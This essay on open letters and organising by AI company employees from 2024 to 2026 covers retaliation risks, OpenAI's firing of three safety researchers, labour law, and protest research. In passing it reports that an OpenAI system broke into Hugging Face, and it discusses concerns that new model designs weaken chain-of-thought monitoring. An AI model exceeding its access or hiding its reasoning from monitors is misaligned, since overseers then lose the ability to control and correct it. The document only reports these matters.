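Kokotajlo risked his equity by refusing to sign OpenAI's exit papers about two months before the Right to Warn letter came out, and OpenAI later said he could keep it. Coxon lost his stock by leaving Anthropic before any of it had vested. Neither lost money by signing a letter. Employees had better reason to fear that a private company would leave them out of a share sale. Anthropic has had less of this power since its stock market debut in November 2026, which Wright (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders*, describes as record-breaking. Staff can sell shares in a listed company on an exchange, usually after an initial waiting period.

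It is hard to know whether any company punished someone for signing one of the 2024 letters. Most of the Right to Warn signers had already left their companies, and most of the rest were anonymous. The September statement on SB 1047 exposed more people to retaliation, because 37 of its signers worked for companies that opposed the bill. A manager who resented a signature could have held back a promotion or a bonus without giving the real reason.

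Signing the Right to Warn letter did not shut everyone out of the industry. Neel Nanda and Daniel Ziegler both signed it, and two years later they signed *Pacing the Frontier* as employees of frontier AI companies. But they are skilled researchers, and the companies compete fiercely to hire such people. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reports that the most sought-after researchers have been offered pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Someone who works on policy or communications can't count on the same demand. A company that rejects her because of a letter will probably tell her only that it chose another candidate.

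A letter that contains nothing confidential gives a company little to sue over. The legal danger comes later, when journalists ask signers for examples, as the hosts of *Hard Fork* asked Kokotajlo. Meta's case against Sarah Wynn-Williams shows how expensive criticism can get, but that case concerns a whole book rather than a letter.

Joshua Achiam predicted in 2024 that safety staff who claimed a right to leak would lose their colleagues' trust. By autumn 2026, some outspoken researchers at OpenAI had plenty of influence. According to Curi, the company's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a planned $25 million donation to a pro-AI political group that some of them had openly criticised. A source close to the Trump administration complained that researchers had "neutered" the company. These researchers had argued in public without claiming a right to leak, so Achiam's prediction may still hold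 for people who do claim one.

### Who carries the risk

Former employees have no job to lose, but they may still own shares they can't yet sell, and their confidentiality agreements still bind them. Current employees who give their names also risk their salaries. Six of the eight former employees who signed the June 2024 letter gave their names, but only one of the five current employees did. Two years later, OpenAI and Anthropic backed the request in *Pacing the Frontier*, and about three-quarters of the people who signed it on the first day gave their names.

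Some current employees have gone further than any letter. After Coxon's resignation in September 2026, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic wrote that he saw a greater than 10 per cent chance of AI killing all humans within a decade, according to *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026), a New York Times article carried by The Irish Times. Julie Steele of OpenAI said AI companies needed to slow down. Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind wrote that he was worried AI "will kill us all". Their prominence may have protected them somewhat, because a company that fired one of them soon afterwards would have faced questions from reporters.

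Signing anonymously removes most of the risk, but it also removes that protection. If a company identifies an anonymous signer and fires her, citing another reason, nobody outside the company would know to ask whether the letter was the real one. To claim retaliation, she would first have to reveal that she signed, and then show that the company already knew.

Research on fraud suggests what employees risk when they go beyond signing a letter. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, examined 216 cases of alleged fraud at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Of the named employees who brought a fraud to light, 82 per cent said they had lost their job, resigned under pressure or had their duties significantly changed. Employees revealed only about a sixth of the frauds, so this figure rests on a few dozen people at most,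 and it leaves out anyone who stayed anonymous and kept their job. Most signers of AI letters resemble these whistleblowers only slightly, since they have not accused a named executive of a crime.

### How OpenAI came to fire three researchers

Korbak, Wang and Balesni worked on keeping AI models under human control. Many leading models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and researchers can read it for signs that a model is planning something it shouldn't. In 2025, before Korbak and Balesni joined OpenAI, the three helped write a paper, with co-authors from the main AI companies, urging developers to preserve this ability, known as monitorability. By summer 2026 they were worried about new designs that let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down.

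The Wall Street Journal gave the fullest account of what followed, in a report that Hindustan Times published as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an internal OpenAI channel, where about two dozen staff could see it, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and others at OpenAI had written a similar proposal. He said he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, got permission to talk to Greenblatt about it, and sent him a version without company secrets.

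Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. METR had hired Greenblatt to help read the logs, and Korbak wrote to him on both OpenAI's messaging system and Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Korbak worried that METR would see too little, while OpenAI executives were worried about how much of the company's intellectual property outsiders would see.

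On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI started looking for the source. It had another reason to be nervous that autumn, when authorities arrested a Saudi national for allegedly bugging sensitive meetings at the company, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

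Later in September OpenAI's security team called in several employees, including the three, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni said the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and wanted to see their chats with him. Some of the researchers had set their Signal messages to disappear. A week later OpenAI summoned the three to separate meetings, all at 2 pm, and fired them.

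OpenAI says the employees it fired broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told NPR that they had done so more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. OpenAI has repeatedly denied firing them for raising safety concerns, but it has not published the details of what they did.

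The three researchers say OpenAI told them different things. Korbak said OpenAI told him, with nothing in writing, that the reason was how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni said OpenAI told him that he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation that he had leaked intellectual property. Wang said OpenAI accused her of repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She had access for recruiting and had asked the company to remove it nearly a year earlier. When she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she reported it within minutes. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the access itself had not been the problem, which leaves it unclear to outsiders what the problem was.

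All three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to The Information. Some of this is compatible with OpenAI's account, since the company may have allowed Balesni to talk to Greenblatt but still objected to the use of Signal. The spokeswoman said OpenAI had not approved Signal, but that using it was not the only reason for the firings. An investigator can't check what an employee passed on in messages that have disappeared, but Korbak's description of disappearing messages as a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley is also fair.

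The blog Astral Codex Ten argues that the leaking accusations now seem false, and that OpenAI was probably angry about the leak and fired some people close to it to make a point. That is possible, but OpenAI's public accusation is broader than leaking to a reporter. For example, an employee could mishandle sensitive information by sending it to a trusted colleague at METR. OpenAI may be keeping its evidence private to protect former staff or because the evidence is weak, and outsiders can't tell which.

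### Three recommendations and what became of them

On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the committees that oversee safety at OpenAI. They did not ask for their jobs back. They wrote that conduct that had been normal a month earlier now seemed to be grounds for dismissal, and that this left "everyone at OpenAI" guessing what was allowed.

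They made three recommendations:

- OpenAI should keep Sam Altman's promise of 12 September to give independent evaluators continuing, employee-like access. It should not use the firings as a pretext for ending its work with METR.
- As long as the company relies on monitorability for safety, it should not go ahead with developments that reduce it further.
- OpenAI should publicly reaffirm that staff may raise concerns inside and outside the company, and should set out clearly how they may work with outside safety organisations.

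OpenAI's research leaders answered the next day in a note that appears in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They stood by the firings and said the investigation had found a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter". But they agreed that preserving monitorability needed a commitment from the whole industry, including OpenAI. They said the company was finalising contracts with outside assessors and that many researchers already worked productively with such organisations. They didn't offer the clearer rules that the three researchers had asked for.

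On 29 October, 20 House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas wrote to Altman. They asked him to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information, and to explain what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why that justified firing them. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that the lawmakers sent 11 sets of questions and wanted answers by 13 November. They called the three "apparent whistleblowers", but the label fits awkwardly because the researchers say they disclosed nothing confidential and were doing their jobs.

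OpenAI has done the most about outside evaluators. On 16 November it signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, so the break with METR that the researchers had feared did not happen. Apollo will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable.

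Apollo also agreed not to publish anything based on what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes these terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements but thought they fell short of the employee-level access Altman had promised.

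Wang feared that employees would be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. His evidence is second-hand and he has a grievance, but the fear would be reasonable even if OpenAI had good grounds for all three dismissals. Staff know that the company fired people over contacts with outsiders, but they don't know which contacts it objected to. Some people have still talked to the press. Wright notes that a November Axios report on safety disputes at OpenAI and Anthropic drew on more than two dozen interviews, though the sources were anonymous.

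In this case, private contact with outsiders was far more dangerous than a public signature, which is somewhat reassuring for someone deciding whether to sign a letter. By the three researchers' count, 394 OpenAI employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which the company had helped to word. But safety researchers can hardly avoid contact with outsiders, since much of the expertise they need is at places like METR and Redwood. A company that wanted to punish a signer could probably find an old message to object to.

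In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that he believes he lost his job because he had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents. SB 53 might help him if he could show that those warnings contributed to his firing, because it protects safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to their managers. The law would not cover his conversations with METR, which is neither a public authority nor part of OpenAI.

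### Aschenbrenner's dismissal in 2024

OpenAI had fired safety researchers over alleged leaks before. In April 2024 it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov after an internal investigation, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner said the document he had shared was harmless and attributed his firing to a memo he had sent the board about weak security. An OpenAI spokeswoman later told the New York Times that the concerns he raised had not led to his departure.

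The firing came two months before the Right to Warn letter, so it can't have been a punishment for signing. It may help explain why all four current OpenAI employees who signed in June did so anonymously. They had just seen a colleague lose his job in a dispute over what counted as confidential, which the company is the first to decide.

### What labour law covers

American employers can generally dismiss people for any reason the law does not forbid. The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 forbids private employers to punish "concerted activity", which usually means two or more employees, with or without a union, acting together over their pay or working conditions. Astral Codex Ten, whose author has talked to people organising AI staff, suggests that two employees standing behind a sign reading "OpenAI Safety Union" would be enough. An open letter with several signers easily meets the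 requirement to act together.

The connection to work is the harder part. The Supreme Court took a fairly generous view of it in *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978). Workers at a Texas paper company wanted to hand out a union newsletter that criticised the president for vetoing a higher minimum wage and urged workers to oppose adding the state's "right-to-work" law, which weakens unions, to the state constitution. The company objected that it had no control over either subject. The court ruled that employees keep their protection when they appeal to legislators to improve their situation as employees, but added that the connection to their interests as employees can become too remote for protection.

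A catastrophe caused by AI would harm nearly everyone, including AI employees at work, but it probably wouldn't count as a threat to their working conditions. According to Astral Codex Ten, a general disaster counts only if it would harm working conditions more than it harms everything else.

The act also excludes supervisors, meaning people with real authority to hire, discipline or direct others. A senior researcher who assigns work to a team might count as one without realizing it. The act may therefore not have protected Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, the Anthropic manager who condemned the industry's project beside her signature in July.

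Employees can also lose protection by attacking their employer's product. In 1953 the Supreme Court let a television station fire technicians who had handed out leaflets criticising its programmes, because the leaflets did not mention their labour dispute. An engineer who writes that her company's model is dangerous runs a similar risk unless she ties the criticism to how the company treats its staff.

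The table applies these rules to the main letters. No court has ruled on any of them, so the last column is a guess.

| Letter | Connection to working conditions | Protected by federal labour law? |
|---|---|---|
| Right to Warn, June 2024 | Strong: asks employers to change contracts and not to retaliate | Probably, for current US employees who are not supervisors |
| Saunders and Kokotajlo on SB 1047, August 2024 | Partial: praises whistleblower protection but argues mostly about safety | Hardly matters, because both had left |
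| Employees' statement on SB 1047, September 2024 | Indirect: the bill protected whistleblowers, but the signers wrote about public danger | Doubtful |
| *We Will Not Be Divided*, February 2026 | Weak: concerns what a customer may do with the models | Probably not |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Weak as written, although automated research could replace researchers | Probably not |

The Right to Warn signers easily meet the act's test for protected requests. If a company had refused their fourth demand and a signer had then published the company's secrets, the act would probably not have protected the disclosure. It also would not have protected a signer at Google DeepMind's London offices.

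A petition at Meta in May 2026 is a much clearer case, because it opposed surveillance at work, which is a working condition. The company had started recording employees' computer use, including mouse movements and keystrokes, to train AI models. More than 1,600 workers signed the petition, according to *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley’s AI Push* (Bansal, 2026).

California law may give signers of the other letters some of the protection that the federal act does not. Sections 1101 and 1102 of the state's Labor Code forbid employers to control employees' political activities or to influence them by threatening dismissal. California courts have read "political activity" broadly enough to include supporting a cause. An employee at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters who publicly asked the governor to sign SB 1047 therefore probably had more protection under state law than under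 the federal act. Neither law would stop a company from firing an employee for a real breach of confidentiality.

### Organising, and the power of being hard to replace

In September 2026, two days after Coxon announced his resignation, the former OpenAI employee Pamela Mishkin announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff. The Irish Times reports that it aims to help workers collectively "hold a company to its safety commitments". Mishkin suggested that people wondering whether to leave should also ask how to use their leverage if they stayed. Employees considering quitting or blowing the whistle can get confidential legal advice from Psst, a nonprofit for technology workers.

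Astral Codex Ten makes the boldest case for organising, arguing that the law matters most in jobs where an employer can easily replace everyone who complains, and that very few people can do frontier AI research. If a dozen top researchers threatened to walk out, their company would want to negotiate even if the law didn't require it, because firing them would damage its research and make national news. On this view, employees could strike even over safety issues unrelated to working conditions.

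OpenAI's history partly supports this. The board's attempt to remove Altman in 2023 failed after 95 per cent of the staff signed a letter demanding that it resign and reinstate him, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. But those employees wanted their chief executive back. Staff who want to slow down a profitable product would be opposing him, and they could have less support from colleagues, some of whom would be waiting for shares to rise in value.

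The October firings suggest that signers can't rely on rare expertise to protect them. OpenAI fired Korbak, Wang and Balesni even though all three had such expertise and two had worked on the investigation of the company's worst safety failure. A company can manage without three researchers much more easily than without thirty, so bargaining power comes from acting together and agreeing beforehand what to do if the company dismisses someone. Most letters contain no such agreement, so the other signers haven't committed to help anyone who loses her job.

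Organised staff could also try to solve the problem that worried Google and OpenAI employees in February, when each company feared that the other would give in. Astral Codex Ten imagines OpenAI ordering its researchers to build a less monitorable model because Anthropic will otherwise do it first. The OpenAI group could ask its counterpart at Anthropic whether its members would strike if their company built one. If they would, neither company would need to fear the other. Executives who made such a deal might break antitrust law. The author thinks workers would face less scrutiny, though he concedes that his example may be borderline legal. The deal also wouldn't stop Meta or a Chinese company from building such a model.

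Google DeepMind employees in Britain voted in May 2026 to unionise, which Lovely, in *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak*, calls a first for a frontier AI company. They did so partly out of concern about Google's military work, the subject of that spring's letters, and were not seeking higher pay.

Few American technology workers belong to unions. Andrias reports in *The tech workers building AI are scared of it, too* that 1.3 per cent of employees in professional and technical services are members, against 6 per cent in the private sector as a whole. The usual explanation is that technology workers are well paid and see themselves as professionals on management's side. She thinks the same culture can push them to organise, because many chose the work believing it would benefit society and feel betrayed when it doesn't. In 2018 Google employees campaigned against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme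 that used AI to analyse drone footage, and the company later announced that it would not renew the contract.

AI researchers may not stay hard to replace, since many of them are trying to automate their own work. If they succeed, Lovely expects them to lose their leverage first and everyone else to lose theirs later. Astral Codex Ten urges employees to act soon, because AI that improves itself could start to make them obsolete as early as 2027.

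## Why employees ask for precise things, and whether it works

Some of the letters since 2024 made demands that one person could have granted with a signature, while others made demands that would have required several companies or countries to act together. The table compares the main ones, and includes an April 2026 letter from Google employees and a court brief that former OpenAI employees filed in April 2025.

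| Letter | Addressee | Requests | Could the addressee grant them alone? | Can outsiders check? | Signers | Employer's stance | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right to Warn, June 2024 | Frontier AI companies | 4 | Yes | Contracts yes, culture hardly | 13 | OpenAI agreed that debate matters and pointed to its hotline | Partly met |
| Saunders and Kokotajlo on SB 1047, August 2024 | Newsom and legislative leaders | 1 | Yes, together | Yes | 2 | OpenAI opposed the bill | Passed, then vetoed |
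| Statement on SB 1047, September 2024 | Newsom | 1 | Yes | Yes | 113 at first | OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill; Anthropic cautiously favoured it | Vetoed |
| Court brief, April 2025 | A federal court | 1 | Only by ruling against OpenAI | Formal control yes, real control hardly | 12 | OpenAI was the defendant | OpenAI kept nonprofit control |
| *We Will Not Be Divided*, February 2026 | Leaders of Google and OpenAI | 1, covering two uses | No, it needed both | Only if contracts become public | 900 or more | Altman claimed the same limits | Both signed separate deals |
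| Letter to Pichai, April 2026 | Google's chief executive | 1 | Yes | Partly | More than 560 | Google was about to sign | Refused |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | US government | 1 | No, it needed other countries | Hardly | 1,134 on the first day | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it | No new law by early December |
| Three fired researchers, October 2026 | OpenAI's safety committees | 3 | Mostly, with company leaders | Evaluators yes, culture hardly | 3 | OpenAI stood by the firings but agreed with parts of the letter | Partly met |

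The twelve former employees filed their brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which was planning a restructuring that would have ended its nonprofit's control of the business. They argued that giving up this control would betray OpenAI's mission, and described how the company had used the nonprofit's role to recruit and reassure staff. Lawrence Lessig represented them. Four of the twelve, Hilton, Kokotajlo, Saunders and Wainwright, had signed the Right to Warn letter.

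Less than four weeks later, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. The company credited talks with civic leaders and with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who could have challenged the restructuring. The two attorneys general had far more power over OpenAI than a dozen of its former employees did, though the brief may have added to the pressure.

### Five possible reasons

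The first possible reason is that people who disagree about the danger can still agree on a procedure. Among the Right to Warn signers, Kokotajlo expected a catastrophe and Nanda had nothing to warn about, but both could want an anonymous reporting channel. At least one signer, Hilton, had a broad coalition in mind and hoped to win over researchers who worried more about bias.

But *Pacing the Frontier* brought together people who disagreed just as much, and its request was the vaguest of all. According to Korbak and colleagues, Jasmine Wang coined the term "pacing" that the statement popularised. The word suited everyone because it didn't specify a speed. Both letters ask for a way of dealing with danger without saying how large the danger is. That explains why signers choose procedures, but not why they would spell one out in detail, since every added detail gives somebody a reason not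 to sign.

Confidentiality is the best-documented reason, because the signers gave it themselves. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* says that their confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". They could not publish a worrying test result, so they asked for permission to publish one. Saunders and Kokotajlo repeated the point to Newsom that August in their *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers*, writing that if a developer is doing something seriously unsafe, "the employees at the lab will be the first ...".

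This explains the letters about whistleblowing and not much else. The Google and OpenAI employees who wrote about the Pentagon did not need secret evidence, because Anthropic's dispute was already in the newspapers. The signers of *Pacing the Frontier* could cite figures Anthropic had published about its own code.

Employees may also ask for changes to their contracts because a company finds it hard to contradict them about what those contracts say. It can dispute an engineer's judgment of a model's abilities, but it will struggle to tell her that she has misread a clause she had to sign to keep her shares. Nataliya Nedzhvetskaya and JS Tan, in *The Role of Workers in AI Ethics and Governance* (2022), identify three grounds on which workers claim a say over AI: they are subject to the system or rule in question, they should control the product of their own labour, and they know the technology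 first-hand.

The letters fit these grounds rather well. The Right to Warn signers complained about agreements that bound them. The employees who wrote to Newsom in 2024 said from experience that it was "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test their models, Axios reported. The signers of the February 2026 letter objected to the Pentagon's demands for "permission to use our models", as quoted by Engadget, and "our" presumably included the people who had built them. But none of the signers has said they chose a demand because they had special authority over it, so that motive is an inference. Only the Right to Warn letter and the fired researchers' third recommendation are mainly about how a company treats its staff.

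The same idea has a legal version. The Astral Codex Ten post *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* points out that whistleblower protection, auditing requirements and the staffing of safety teams are workplace issues as well as safety issues, which could bring them under labour law. The post is advice for future organisers, though, and the earlier signers may never have considered the legal argument.

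A fourth possible reason is that a company finds it harder to answer a checkable request with general assurances. Saunders's commentary on the Right to Warn letter gives some direct support for this, since he wanted employees and the public to be able to tell whether a company was broadly keeping to the principles. OpenAI still tried to answer the letter this way, praising debate and pointing to a hotline it already had. The letter's precise wording later let outsiders compare the hotline with the request and see that no independent body received the reports.

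The fired researchers' letter allows a closer test, because it made three requests of the same company on the same day. On monitorability, OpenAI's reply, reproduced in Financial Express, offered little more than agreement in principle, which commits the company to very little. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* quotes Wang complaining on X that the leadership was "saying that they strongly agree with our letter". The request for outside evaluators was easier to check, since anyone could ask whether a contract existed, and OpenAI had signed agreements by November. But Altman had already promised this in September, so the researchers may only have made it more awkward for him to back out.

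A deadline would make it even harder for a company to respond with assurances alone, because without a deadline, a company that has done nothing can always say it is working on the demand. The Astral Codex Ten post suggests that staff demand independent evaluators with employee-level access by a particular date. None of the letters in the table set a deadline, although the veto deadline and the Pentagon's ultimatum imposed dates from outside.

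Finally, a limited request may be safer to sign, because an employee who asks for a better hotline has not accused her boss of anything. This explanation is plausible but almost entirely inferred. Yet several people have said things under their own names that were not in any letter they were asked to sign. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* reprints posts that the three wrote shortly before they lost their jobs. Mikita Balesni thought AI was more than 10 per cent likely to kill all humans. Tomek Korbak wrote, "I'm quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does", and added that he was very happy to be allowed to say it.

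People this outspoken did not think they needed cautious wording to feel safe. OpenAI denies that it fired them for what they said. Cautious wording is more likely to matter to colleagues who have never posted about their employer and are deciding whether to sign, but such people rarely leave a record of their reasons.

### What precision costs

A company can do what a letter literally asks for without achieving the letter's purpose. "Employee-like access" for outside evaluators is less precise than it sounds, because employees do not all see the same things. Anthropic made a deal in October 2026 to give METR's staff this kind of access, including office space and internal tools. According to Hindustan Times, it told its employees that they should share information with METR, except for model architectures and some other information with a high risk of leaking. OpenAI had run a pilot with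 METR and Redwood Research, and METR said OpenAI redacted some of the findings METR could share.

Anthropic has a reasonable motive for keeping its architectures secret, since a leak could help every competitor. But the fired researchers were most worried about architectures. An evaluator might have a desk, a badge and an account on the internal messaging system and still not learn that the next model will be harder to monitor.

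The OpenAI restructuring raises a similar problem. When OpenAI completed it in October 2025, the nonprofit kept the power to appoint the directors of the business, which most lawyers would call control. But nearly the same people sat on both boards, so if the nonprofit's directors ever need to overrule the business's directors, most of them will be overruling their own decisions. The twelve former employees got the structure they had argued for, but nobody can tell from it whether the nonprofit would hold back a dangerous model that was profitable.

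Asking for a particular bill has a different drawback, because signers endorse all of its clauses. Newsom (2024) did not mention whistleblowers in his veto message on SB 1047. He agreed with much of the employees' case, writing that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" and that a California-only approach might well be warranted. He objected to regulating models by their size and cost.

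The employees asked him to sign the bill, and he clearly refused, for reasons that had little to do with their experience. They could instead have asked him to protect AI whistleblowers in whichever bill he preferred. That would have been harder to refuse outright but much easier to put off, since he could have agreed and then waited for a better bill. So asking him to sign a specific bill by 30 September was probably sensible, even though it failed.

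Precise demands can also draw attention away from the larger danger. Right to Warn begins with the risk of human extinction and ends with demands for reporting procedures. A company could adopt all four of its principles and hear every warning without slowing down. The signers might reply that warnings would at least reach people who could stop the company. That is true, but the letter leaves the hardest decision, whether to stop it, to those people.

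The February 2026 letter was narrower still, covering only two military uses. Sofia Liguori, who resigned from Google DeepMind that October, objected to military integration more broadly, including Google's cloud contract with the Israeli government. In *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza* (HR NEWS), she said that petitions had not been enough and that staff should have gone on strike. She also thought that attention to rogue AI models excuses company leaders from responsibility for what they are choosing to do now. In her view, a letter can miss the main danger by being too general as well as too specific.

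*Pacing the Frontier* avoided some of these drawbacks by naming the danger and leaving the remedy open, but reporters then described its request differently. Washenko (2026), in *AI company employees petition US government for regulation*, presented it as a request for regulation, while other reporters called it a request for a slowdown. The signers had not explicitly asked for either, but their wording was open enough to make both descriptions plausible.

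### Why the number of signatures does not settle it

The signer counts at OpenAI and Google cast doubt on the idea that detailed demands put people off. The overall totals do suggest it, since the Right to Warn letter had four detailed demands and 13 signers, while *Pacing the Frontier* had one loose request and more than a thousand.

| | SB 1047 statement, September 2024 | *We Will Not Be Divided*, by 28 February 2026 | *Pacing the Frontier*, 28 July 2026 |
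|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI employees | 15 | 93 | 330 |
| Google employees | 19, all at DeepMind | 573 | 191 |
| Request | Sign one bill | Refuse two military uses | Prepare ways to pace automated AI research |

At OpenAI, 22 times as many employees signed in July 2026 as in September 2024. Much of that increase came from the company's growth, and the share of staff who signed only roughly tripled. Over the same period, OpenAI went from opposing the request to helping write it, models became far more capable, and an OpenAI system broke into another company. Any of these could explain the tripling, even if the wording had no effect.

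The change between February and July 2026 is more informative. Signatures at OpenAI rose by a factor of three and a half, while those at Google fell by two-thirds. If broad wording attracted people everywhere, both numbers should have risen. More likely, many Google employees cared about military work, which has divided the company since 2018, while the July statement appealed most to people who build models and worry about automated research.

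The letters also collected signatures differently. *We Will Not Be Divided* went online about a day before the Pentagon's deadline and had grown to nearly 900 signatures by the time Fortune (2026) wrote about it in March, whereas *Pacing the Frontier* had most of its signatures on the day it came out. Both letters allowed anonymous signatures, but people who would sign only anonymously had less to fear when *Pacing the Frontier* came out in July. As far as anyone knows, the Right to Warn group never tried to collect hundreds of names.

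Even the total number of frontier company employees is uncertain. Wang guessed that the 1,386 people who had signed *Pacing the Frontier* by autumn were 8 to 10 per cent of them. But LinkedIn headcounts for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind alone total about 26,000, which would make the share roughly 5 per cent, and adding Meta's staff would lower it. Her guess may be closer if she was thinking only of researchers.

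A fair test would show different wordings of a letter to randomly chosen employees of the same company in the same week. Nobody seems to have run one, and a company would hesitate to allow it.

### Google in 2018

Google employees made precise demands six years before the Right to Warn letter. In spring 2018 more than 3,100 of them, later more than 4,000, signed a letter to Sundar Pichai about Project Maven, the Pentagon's drone-footage programme. They wrote that "Google should not be in the business of war". They asked the company to cancel the project, and to adopt and enforce a policy that neither it nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. About a dozen employees resigned over the issue.

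In June Google told staff that it would not renew the contract when it expired the following year. A week later it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms, but said it would keep working with the military in other areas. The signers got most of their first request, after a delay of some months, and a weaker version of the second.

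Google kept its promise to leave Project Maven, but the Pentagon continued the project with other suppliers, including Palantir. Google's ban on weapons and surveillance lasted until February 2025, and a year later the company was negotiating the classified deal that the February 2026 signers feared. Employees could check in 2019 that the contract had ended, but at no point could they confirm that the policy would last.

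The walkout of 1 November 2018 was much larger. It followed a New York Times report that Google had given an executive a $90 million exit package after finding an accusation of sexual misconduct against him credible. He denied the accusation. The organisers estimated that about 20,000 employees and contractors walked out in some 50 cities. That would be around a fifth of Google's workforce if all of them had been employees.

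They had five demands:

- an end to forced arbitration, which kept employees from taking harassment and discrimination claims to court
- a commitment to end inequality in pay and opportunity
- a public report on sexual harassment at the company
- a clear, uniform process for reporting misconduct safely and anonymously
- a chief diversity officer who reports directly to the chief executive, and an employee representative on the board

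Google moved fastest on arbitration. Within a week it made arbitration optional for individual claims of sexual harassment and assault, and in February 2019 it announced it would end mandatory arbitration for all disputes with its employees. It also promised more information about investigations and a better reporting process, but it did not put an employee on the board.

Few demands are easier to check than the one for a board seat, since anyone can read a list of directors. Google still refused it, probably because an employee director would have shared the power to decide everything else. The arbitration demand was about as precise, but meeting it only exposed Google to some lawsuits. OpenAI's response to its three fired researchers follows the same pattern on a smaller scale. Clear written rules on contact with outside safety groups would be easy to write and verify, but they would limit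 the company's discretion over whom to discipline, and OpenAI did not offer any.

These comparisons within one letter are more useful than comparisons between letters, since the signers, the date and the employer stay the same. They suggest that a precise demand makes it easier to see when a company refuses, and that companies decide what to refuse mainly by how much they would have to give up. But four demands in June 2024, three in October 2026 and seven at Google are very few cases, and companies rarely explain their choices.

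### Research on limited demands

Sociologists have studied the same question in protest movements. William Gamson's *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975) examined 53 American groups that challenged an authority between 1800 and 1945, including labour unions, abolitionists and small radical parties. For each group, he asked whether its opponents came to accept it as a legitimate representative of its members, and whether those members gained new advantages. A group can achieve one without the other. For example, a company might meet regularly with a staff group but change nothing, which Gamson called co-optation, or give staff what they want while refusing to deal with the group, which he called preemption.

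| Outcome | Accepted? | New advantages? | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full response | Yes | Yes | 20 |
| Preemption | No | Yes | 6 |
| Co-optation | Yes | No | 5 |
| Collapse | No | No | 22 |

Of the 53 groups, 26 won new advantages. Groups that wanted to remove or replace their opponents rarely won, and this was the clearest difference between winners and losers. Groups with a single issue also tended to do better than groups with several.

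Homer Steedly and John Foley reanalysed his data in *The Success of Protest Groups* (1979), looking at many characteristics at once. They found that avoiding displacement goals mattered most, followed by having allies and avoiding internal splits. Specific and limited goals also helped, but ranked fourth. This is the most direct evidence that precise demands work, though it is modest.

Jack Goldstone made a more serious challenge in *The Weakness of Organization* (1980). He argued that a group's organisation and tactics made little difference after accounting for displacement goals, and that groups tended to win during national crises such as wars and depressions. Gamson disputed Goldstone's recoding of the cases. Scott Frey, Thomas Dietz and Linda Kalof returned to the data in 1992 and again found that displacement goals and internal splits mattered most.

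Goldstone's point about timing applies to the AI letters. OpenAI dropped its non-disparagement terms during a scandal over its exit papers, before the Right to Warn letter was published. Its executives endorsed pacing a week after the company disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. A letter's success may depend more on whether it arrives during a scandal than on how carefully it was written, so a letter that succeeds may not have been well planned.

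Measuring success by a group's own goals also biases the results toward groups with modest demands, because they are more likely to get everything they ask for. If one group wants a hotline and another wants a halt to dangerous research, and both get a hotline, only the first counts as a success, even though the outcome is the same. Groups may also choose modest goals because they can see that their opponents are ready to concede them.

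Gamson's groups were also mostly outsiders, whereas the signers of these letters work, or used to work, for the organisations they want to change. The best-known exception to his main finding is the OpenAI staff's successful revolt against their board in 2023, which had about as clear a displacement goal as employees can have. But Microsoft had offered to hire all of the staff, an advantage few protest groups have.

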